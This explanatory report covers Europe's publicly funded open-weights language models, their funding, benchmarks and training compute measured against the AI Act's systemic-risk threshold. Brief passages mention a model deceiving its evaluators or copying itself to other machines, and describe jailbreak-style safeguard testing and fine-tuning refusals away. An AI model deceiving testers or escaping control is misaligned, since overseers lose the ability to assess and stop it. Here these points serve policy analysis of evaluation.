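# Europe's publicly funded language models and the EU's capacity to evaluate them

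## Background: public language models and the AI Act's rules for models

Public language models are AI models for text trained mainly with public money or mainly on public supercomputers. Europe has several, including the EU-funded OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM, Spain's ALIA and Switzerland's Apertus. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office, which also runs AI funding programmes. The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those that could cause large-scale harm, and identifying them requires testing.

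### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A model's "size" usually means how many parameters it has, from about a billion for a small model to more than a trillion for the largest.

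Training starts with pretraining, in which the developers set the parameters to random values and feed the model trillions of tokens from web pages, books and program code. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training thus lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The average would reach zero only if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1. The correct token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data by hand (the AI Act's term for this is "self-supervision"). Pretraining a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The amount of computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition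 or multiplication of two numbers.

The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on sample requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning), and often on ratings of its own replies. At this stage, most developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon, which a base model has not been trained to do.

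A developer can keep a model's parameters on its own servers and sell access, as most of the leading American companies do with their best models, or it can publish the parameters for anyone to download. A model with published parameters is said to have open weights. Outsiders can run, study and retrain it without asking, and the developer cannot take back copies that have been downloaded. Most of Europe's public models are released with open weights.

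### Why European governments pay for their own

Language is the most obvious reason for public funding. The EU has 24 official languages, and Spain alone adds Catalan, Basque and Galician. Commercial developers train largely on English and have little to gain from extra work on Maltese or Irish, because training text and customers are scarce. The argument is weaker for French or German, which the leading commercial models handle well.

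Governments also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. The EU sees its deep reliance on American software companies as a vulnerability and wants more independence from both Washington and Beijing, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), which ranks the bloc a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. No foreign company can withdraw or reprice a model that European institutions trained on European machines and whose weights anyone can copy.

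Researchers have their own interest in public models because they can query a closed commercial model but usually cannot see its training text or rerun any part of its training. Several public projects set out to publish their data and code along with the weights, so that others can check how the model came to behave as it does.

### Models and systems

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately, which determines which rules apply and who enforces them. The Act defines a system as a machine-based product that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of such a product and becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu (a recital is an explanatory paragraph that precedes a law's articles).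 For example, if a software firm downloads a file of weights, which is a model, and uses it to build a chatbot for a town hall, the chatbot is a system and the firm has its own duties.

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk, from practices that the Act bans to uses with minimal or no risk. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs counts as high-risk whichever model it uses.

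The rules for models apply whatever the model's eventual use. They fall on the provider, the body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition expressly includes public authorities and applies whether or not the provider charges money, as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the current law, shows. Duties begin when the model reaches the market, whether as a download, through a programming interface or inside the provider's own product. The Act does not cover research and prototyping before that point.

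The line between models and systems is less clear in practice than in the Act. *Recital 97* dates from a time when a chatbot was the typical product, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that terms from earlier machine learning fit today's large language models poorly. AI agents, programs that let a model use tools and carry out a task over many steps, are difficult to classify. The European Commission thinks an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface. It says only "typically" because the Act does not define agents.

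A model that can do little in a chat window may do much more with a web browser and a place to run code, so anyone testing it has to build part of a system around it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties for models. Its safety chapter covers only model providers, but they are to take into account the software that others will foreseeably build around a model and the computing power available when it runs.

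### The two tiers of general-purpose models

The Act's model rules apply only to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The larger public models are well above this threshold.

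Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

- to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities
- to inform companies that build on the model about what it can and cannot do
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training content

Under the AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider that releases its model under a free licence, with the weights and the information on architecture and usage public, is exempt from the duties on documentation and on informing other companies. The Act requires providers to record in the technical documentation how they tested the model and what the results were. The provider of a public model that qualifies for the exemption therefore does not have to keep this record for the authorities.

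The stricter tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for general-purpose models. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from any of these requirements.

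### What "systemic risk" means

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as models improve, and a model that would have led the world in 2023 can be unremarkable today. The European Commission expects the set of systemic-risk models to change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts.

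The Commission also accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for example through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent). This matters for public models, which trail the frontier and which the definition alone would seem to exclude. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depends on how the provider releases the model and whether users can remove its guardrails, which open weights make easier. A public model of middling ability could in principle deserve more attention than its training compute suggests, but the law gives no formula for how much more, so that is a matter of judgment.

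Which harms are at issue? The Code of Practice has four that providers must always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.** A model might lower the barriers for someone who wants to design, obtain or use such a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People might no longer be able to direct or stop a model, for instance one that copies itself to other machines.
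- **Cyber offence.** A model might find weaknesses in software and help attackers exploit them, or do so itself.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model might shift people's beliefs or behaviour by deception, and do it on a scale that no human campaign could match.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed these four risks and added threats to fundamental rights. The Code also requires providers to look for risks to fundamental rights, but as part of a wider search rather than as a fixed item on the list.

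### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what a model can do and how it behaves. Two kinds matter most for systemic risk.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous. The testers pick a scenario, such as an attack on a company network, and turn it into tasks with a known solution. They run the model on those tasks many times and compare its success rate with that of other models or of people. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Others take much more work, such as a simulated network that the model has to break into.

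Capability tests usually go wrong by underestimating what a model can do. A model can fail because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it no tools or stopped it too early, when a more patient attacker would succeed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code therefore requires testers to draw out a model's full ability with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and to match the skills of the people likely to misuse it. The examples given include more computing time per answer, better prompts, extra tools and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. Testers must also guard against the model deceiving them during the evaluation.

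A safeguard test assumes that a model may have a dangerous ability and measures how well the protections around it hold. These protections are the refusals that the model learned in training, which a base model lacks, and any filters that screen its input and output. Testers rephrase a forbidden request, hide it in a story or translate it into another language, and record how much effort it takes before the model complies. If the weights are open, anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filters and train the refusals away, so the useful result is how few resources this takes.

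Both kinds of test need more access than the public has to a commercial model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, asks developers for a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, access for fine-tuning, and regular technical talks with the company's own testers. The Code has a similar list for external evaluators, who are independent of the provider. As Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it, they should be able to see the model's internal activity, raw probabilities and written reasoning, and should get the version with the fewest safety measures. Providers that sign the Code must bring in such evaluators unless their model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find any evaluators after reasonable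 efforts.

Open weights remove most of the difficulty of getting access to a public model for testing. A tester can download the model, record its internal activity, fine-tune it and, if the developer has also published the base model, start from a version that never had safeguards. Talking to the developers still helps. Expertise is scarcer than access, because judging whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work takes a specialist, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. UK AISI gives this as a reason for governments to do such testing themselves, since state-backed evaluators can draw on national security expertise that others lack.

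Cost also limits evaluation. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, recommends testing in tiers, using cheaper measures of capability and safety to decide which models undergo rigorous and expensive evaluation. This is sensible when staff are limited, but it relies heavily on the cheaper tests, and the centre describes the available safety benchmarks as still in development. The Code similarly requires light, often automated, evaluations at set points during development and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. These requirements bind only signatories that provide systemic-risk models. Other providers of systemic-risk models must satisfy the Commission by other means, and providers of models below that tier have no legal duty to test for systemic risk.

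### When the rules apply

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model that reaches the market on or after that date. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and it offered to treat signatories of the Code who fell short as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties, including by demanding access to a model to evaluate it and by imposing fines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Public models fall into both groups, so some of the older ones do not yet have to meet the duties.

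Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and moved many of its dates, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the three dates for models unchanged, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke confirms. The deadline for older models remains in Article 111(3), but it is easy to overlook because the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* mentions only national test environments for AI in its entry for 2 August 2027.

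The law is in force and the Commission can act on it, but the duty to look for systemic risk applies only to models in the stricter tier. A model enters that tier when it passes a compute threshold or when the Commission designates it. The Commission can hardly designate a model for its capabilities unless someone has noticed them. If one of Europe's public models did pose a systemic risk, who would find out, and how?

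## The public models: funding, builders and releases

OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM, ALIA and Apertus have released models with open weights, and the table below covers the largest model from each project. Most of its figures come from the developers' own documents: OpenEuroLLM's announcement *Prelude 9B*, the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), and two model cards (descriptions that developers publish with the weights), *ALIA-40b Model Card* and Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*.

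| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Languages | Supercomputer | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | 9.1 billion | about 10 trillion | 35 or 36 | Leonardo, Italy | by early December 2026 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | about 4 trillion | 35 | EuroHPC machines | December 2025 |
| ALIA-40B | 40.4 billion | 9.37 trillion | 35 | MareNostrum 5, Spain | January 2025 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | over 1,000 | Alps, Switzerland | July 2026 |

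All four models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. Apertus also has an acceptable use policy that people must agree to before downloading the model. The language column counts the languages in the training text, but a model may be fluent in far fewer.

The projects train on supercomputers that public bodies bought mainly for science. Three of the projects use machines from EuroHPC, the joint undertaking of the EU and participating states that buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers. Developers apply for computing time, measured in GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour), so cash budgets leave out much of the cost. OpenEuroLLM and the Swiss programme behind Apertus each received more than 10 million GPU hours. Renting that much time would cost each project about $20 million, assuming a price of two dollars per GPU hour.

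### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) names Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague as coordinator and AMD Silo AI, the Finnish AI laboratory of the American chip company AMD, as co-lead. The partners listed in OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* include the universities of Helsinki, Oslo and Turku, Germany's Fraunhofer IAIS, and companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn. The EU partly funds the project through its Digital Europe Programme (grant agreement 101195233).

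The consortium spent its first year mostly on preparation. It put shared copies of training datasets on several supercomputers and trained a series of small, two-billion-parameter models to find out how much of each language to include in the training data. It also worked with the EuroLLM team to generate synthetic text for languages with too little existing text.

Computing time has been the main constraint. In December 2025 the project obtained its 10 million GPU hours, enough to run 1,024 GPUs for more than a year. The hours are spread across LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. OpenEuroLLM (2025) described itself as the first AI project to get such "strategic" access at several EuroHPC centres. Even so, Hajič said in March 2026 that securing enough compute for the final models remained a significant challenge.

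Prelude 9B is the consortium's first official model. The consortium trained it on 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs and closely followed the design of Qwen 3, an open-weights model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also made its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer built around English tends to split words in smaller languages, such as Finnish or Maltese, into many short pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run in those languages.

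About 80% of Prelude's training text is English, mathematics and program code, although the project's purpose is to serve all of Europe's official languages. The other languages share the remaining two trillion tokens or so, or less than 60 billion each if split evenly. The consortium reports that Prelude still ranks consistently among the strongest of the open models it compared on multilingual tests.

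The announcement gives the number of languages as 35, while OpenEuroLLM's card for the training checkpoints gives 36. The card divides these into 41 codes because some languages have more than one. Norwegian, for example, has a code for each of its two written forms.

Besides the weights, OpenEuroLLM has published the training code, the logs, most of the data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers could use these to trace when an ability first appeared and what text the model had been trained on by then.

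Prelude is only a base model, and the consortium warns against deploying it as a chatbot without further training and safety measures. According to the announcement, an instruction-tuned version was due "in the next few weeks", but the download list still marked it as work in progress in early December 2026. A 32-billion-parameter model is to follow, which OpenEuroLLM describes as being in its "opening bars".

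### EuroLLM

EuroLLM is a separate, smaller collaboration, despite the similar name. Its core is a group at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, and André Martins supervises the project, according to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*. CentraleSupélec, a French engineering school, helped design the largest model. The University of Edinburgh, Sorbonne University and several companies also took part, and some of the authors worked on the project while employed at Unbabel, a translation company.

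EuroLLM's technical report credits public funding from Horizon Europe (the EU's research programme), a European Research Council grant and Portugal's recovery plan, while EuroHPC provided the computing time. The team released a 1.7-billion-parameter model in 2024, a 9-billion-parameter model in December 2024 and a 22-billion-parameter model a year later. The 22B model has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM*. The team also published its multilingual web data and its fine-tuning data.

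EuroLLM-22B was trained on 4 trillion tokens, far fewer than the other three models in the table. The team tried to compensate by choosing the text carefully. A classifier scored each web page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team sorted the non-English pages into three tiers. They trained the model on the weakest tier first, for 3.6 trillion tokens, and on the best tier last. In the final phase they also increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000.

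To turn the base model into an assistant, the team collected public sets of questions and had several other open models answer them, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. A further model picked the best answer to each question, and the team trained EuroLLM-22B on the resulting 10.6 million examples. This is common practice, but it qualifies the argument that public models make Europe independent. The team relied on American and Chinese companies continuing to release good models for free, just as OpenEuroLLM relied on Alibaba's published design.

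The next step is to build models that handle images, speech and video as well as text. EuroLLM's website lists two models as coming soon: a 9B model that can read images and a very small one for phones and similar devices. In the release article, *EuroLLM-22B* (2025), the team also promised larger and more powerful models but gave no sizes or dates.

### ALIA

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinates ALIA, a Spanish government programme. The programme is entirely publicly funded, according to BSC's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025). Silicon's *This is ALIA, the AI promoted by the Spanish Government* puts the initial investment at €10.1 million. Some of the money is European. ALIA grew out of Spain's Language Technologies Plan, and work under this plan draws on the EU's Next Generation recovery fund, according to a notice in the official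 gazette, BOE's *Resolución de 27 de marzo de 2026* (2026).

BSC trained ALIA-40B on MareNostrum 5, which it hosts. At times, training used 2,048 GPUs, nearly half the machine's total. When Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced the model in January 2025, training had taken more than eight months and was about three-quarters done.

ALIA's training data reflects its purpose. BSC halved the share of English and code and doubled that of Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, which together make up about 20% of the text. ALIA-40B was therefore trained on nearly as much text in these four languages as Prelude was in all its languages other than English. Much of this text was repeated, because there is not enough Catalan or Basque text to make up that share. BSC trained the model on 1.6 passes through a collection of 2.4 trillion tokens, then two passes through a revised collection of 2.68 trillion,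 which accounts for nearly all of the 9.37 trillion tokens in the table.

The first release was a base model. The instruction-tuned version followed eleven months later, in December 2025, and was fine-tuned on both the work of human translators and machine-generated examples, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025). BSC has since updated this version. According to the *ALIA-40b-instruct Model Card*, version 2601 is better at following instructions and handling untidy input, and further versions will come.

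The ALIA family also includes smaller models called Salamandra. BSC trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, and one version of it translates between the languages of Spain and those of the EU. A model of this size is more practical than ALIA-40B for many public offices because it needs much less hardware.

At ALIA's launch, the Spanish government planned two pilots, one to speed up work at the tax agency and one to improve the diagnosis of heart failure, according to the Portuguese technology site Tek. By December 2025 six organisations were demonstrating tools for legal work, public enquiries, emergency management and news checking, though some of these tools used other models from the same programme. In March 2026 the digital transformation ministry described ALIA as already in use in companies and public administrations (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función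 Pública, 2026). These statements come from ALIA's sponsor and include no user numbers, so they show that ALIA is in use but not how widely.

In April 2026 Spain's state secretary for AI promised further funding to the University of Santiago de Compostela, whose work on Galician had already received €3.4 million, according to Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos* (2026). She also asked the regional government to contribute.

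### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer in Lugano. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project, according to CSCS (2026).

Apertus has no separate published budget. It belongs to the Swiss AI Initiative, which started in December 2023 with over 10 million GPU hours on Alps and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs. The grant covers 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. This support also goes to research on other, specialised models, according to the launch release from Swisscom (2025), the Swiss telecoms company. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing time, and its community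 lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that this is debated.

The first version came out in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English, a much larger share than in Prelude. The developers also tried to exclude text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the text was collected. This leaves the developers with less text than commercial companies use.

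Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) explains that the team trained the existing models further, the smaller on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion. The new version accepts images and audio and can handle about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. It is also better at using external tools and has an optional "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. It cannot yet use tools in that mode, which limits it as an agent. The team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for weaker hardware.

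The use of Apertus is better documented than that of ALIA. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* reports four million downloads, at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative models, including one adapted for Southeast Asian languages. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation can download a model many times. The derivatives matter more for oversight, because their makers may have changed how the model behaves.

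Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, according to the official roadmap.

### Other national projects

Other countries' public projects include Germany's Teuken, Italy's Minerva, Poland's PLLuM, Latvia's TildeOpen, Portugal's AMALIA and the Dutch GPT-NL. Finland has the Poro family, and OpenEuroLLM plans new versions of it.

The projects overlap a good deal. BSC trains ALIA and is also a member of OpenEuroLLM, which works on data with the EuroLLM team. Most of the projects use the same few supercomputers. This overlap spreads expertise but also makes the projects compete for computing time.

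### How good the models are

In February 2026, the EuroLLM team published the most useful comparison, which tested EuroLLM-22B and Apertus 1.0 alongside other open models on the same questions. The table shows five of the tests. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MMLU-ProX is its translated version, with scores averaged here over official EU languages. MATH-500 covers mathematics up to early university level, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs. WMT24++ tests translation, using a program to score the output against a human translation. OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, is fully open, meaning that its data and code are public as well as its weights. The last four models in the table have open weights only.

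| Model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MMLU-ProX, EU languages | Translation, EU languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| Apertus 70B (1.0) | 41.9 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 37.8 | 76.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66.5 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 58.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 67.4 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 65.6 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.4 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 68.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 84.0 |
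| Qwen 3 32B | 74.1 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 81.8 |

EuroLLM-22B matches the best models of its size in translation. The public models are well behind on everything else in the table, even questions in European languages, which are supposed to be their strength. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, EuroLLM-22B scored 26.8% and Apertus 70B 21.4%, about what guessing would give. Qwen 3 32B scored 54.7%.

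OLMo's developers also publish its training data, yet it beats both European models by a wide margin in mathematics and programming. Using only publishable data surely hurts performance, as defenders of the public models often point out, but it can explain only part of the gap. OLMo's developers concentrated on English, and its translation score is the lowest in the table.

The comparison probably favors the public models in one respect, because the team ran every model without extended reasoning, which Qwen 3 supports and EuroLLM-22B does not. The comparison also leaves out ALIA and predates Apertus 1.5 and Prelude.

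Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.5 has improved at following instructions and is more likely to indicate when it lacks information. It still lags on the criterion Liip considers most important, whether the available sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not yet used Apertus in client projects, because it felt the model was not ready. Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, often prefers Apertus for translation but finds it weaker than other open-weights models at multi-step tasks. That weakness matters for systemic risk because attacking a computer network takes several steps.

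Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. The developers' slides from April 2026 also compare it with an older model, calling it comparable and competitive with Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024 (CSCS, 2026). Schlag says the project is not trying to compete with private companies' frontier models.

Open-weights models from outside Europe have meanwhile improved. Europa Press' *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B, un modelo abierto que se acerca a GPT-6 Luna* (4 December 2026) reported that Alibaba had released the first open model of its Qwen4 generation, which runs on a single GPU and comes close to GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's current models. Anyone looking for a capable model to misuse would have little reason to choose a European public one today.

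Further fine-tuning can raise low scores, however. When the EuroLLM team fine-tuned its 9B model again with better examples, its programming score rose from 35.4 to 50.8, although the base model had hardly changed. The team used public data and other developers' open models, and anyone who downloads a public base model can do the same. A test of the released version may therefore underestimate what the model can do after more fine-tuning.

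## Training compute measured against the systemic-risk threshold

None of the four main public models has crossed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the largest Apertus model used about three-quarters of that amount in training. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from just two numbers, both of which the public developers publish.

### Estimating the compute

The standard estimate is

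C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (repeated text counts each time). The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find out how to reduce the error. It needs two more operations per parameter to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs, and another two to calculate how it depends on the parameters themselves.

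For Prelude 9B, the sum is

6 × 9.1 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

which is about one-eighteenth of the systemic-risk threshold.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. This is true of "dense" models, which include all four public models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N should be the number of active parameters, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active for any one token. Using the total would overstate its training compute about tenfold.

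| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D, in FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5% |
| ALIA-40B | 40.4 billion | 9.83 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |
| Apertus 70B (1.0) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 (developers' figure: 6.74 × 10^24) | 63% (67%) |
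| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |

ALIA's token count is slightly higher here than in the previous section because the Barcelona Supercomputing Center later trained the model on another 463 billion tokens, according to the model card for a newer version, BSC-LT's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) gives a higher total for Apertus 1.0 because it counts the operations in each part of the model, including the comparison of each token with the others in its context, which the simple formula leaves out. At the paper's rate of FLOP per token, the total for Apertus 1.5 is about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on roughly 5 trillion more tokens would take it over the threshold. That extra training would need about 2 million GPU hours on Alps, judging by the roughly 6 million the original run took.

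OpenEuroLLM's planned 32-billion-parameter model is much further from the threshold. Training it on as many tokens as Prelude would use about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would need 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

The leading commercial models are harder to compare because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter and token counts of their best models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. If Meta trained it on the 15 trillion tokens that *ÜberWeb* lists for a much smaller Llama model, training took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly five times as much as Apertus 1.5. Today's best closed models presumably took far more. Some well-known open-weights models are in the same range as Apertus. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP if it was trained on the 36 trillion tokens listed for smaller Qwen 3 models.

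### The lower line at 10^23 FLOP

All the models in the table were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission gave this figure in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

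Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the consultation draft had put the line at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its example models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. It did not think the Act should cover such models. The final guidelines use eight other models as examples, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and training compute from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

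Smaller public models can fall on either side of the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. EuroLLM-9B took about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is above the threshold. The 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM would be below it, at 4 × 10^22 FLOP, if it was trained on the same 4 trillion tokens. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below 10^23 FLOP.

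### What counts towards the threshold

The Commission counts compute more broadly for the systemic-risk threshold than for the lower line. For the lower line, only compute that directly updates the parameters matters. For the threshold, providers should include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, according to the European Commission. This covers:

- pretraining and all the provider's later training, including fine-tuning
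- the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible
- the original training of any existing weights that the provider builds on or merges into the model

If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for generating all 100 toward the threshold. Providers can leave out the compute for generating public synthetic data, for testing the model, and for experiments that developers ran only to learn from. They can also leave out the compute for training a larger "parent" model that they use for distillation (training a model to imitate another model's outputs).

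These additions hardly change the totals for the public models. According to *EuroLLM-22B*, the EuroLLM team fine-tuned its 22B model with five passes over 10.6 million examples. If the average example had 1,000 tokens, this took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, or just over 1% of pretraining. Other companies' models wrote many of the answers in the dataset, but the compute used to generate them need not count because the team published the dataset.

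The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so the compute used to train Apertus 1.0 also counts toward Apertus 1.5. A developer that keeps improving an old model can therefore cross the threshold without any single training run reaching it.

Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. Instead of counting operations, they can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The result for Apertus 1.0 is sensitive to these choices. Six million GPU hours at the peak speed that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip, 989 trillion operations per second, would come to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips in Alps belong to the same generation as the H100. The Commission's worked examples assume that training achieves half the peak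 speed, which would put Apertus 1.0 at 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

Apertus ran at about a third of its GPUs' peak speed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 723 tokens per second per GPU, which agrees well with their total of 6.74 × 10^24 operations. The operation count is clearly the better estimate. Still, one careless assumption can change which side of the threshold a model this close to it falls on. If the estimate of 7.6 × 10^24 for Apertus 1.5 were off by the full 30%, the true figure could be as high as 9.9 × 10^24.

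### When someone else modifies the model

Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The new provider's basic duties cover only the modification. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties.

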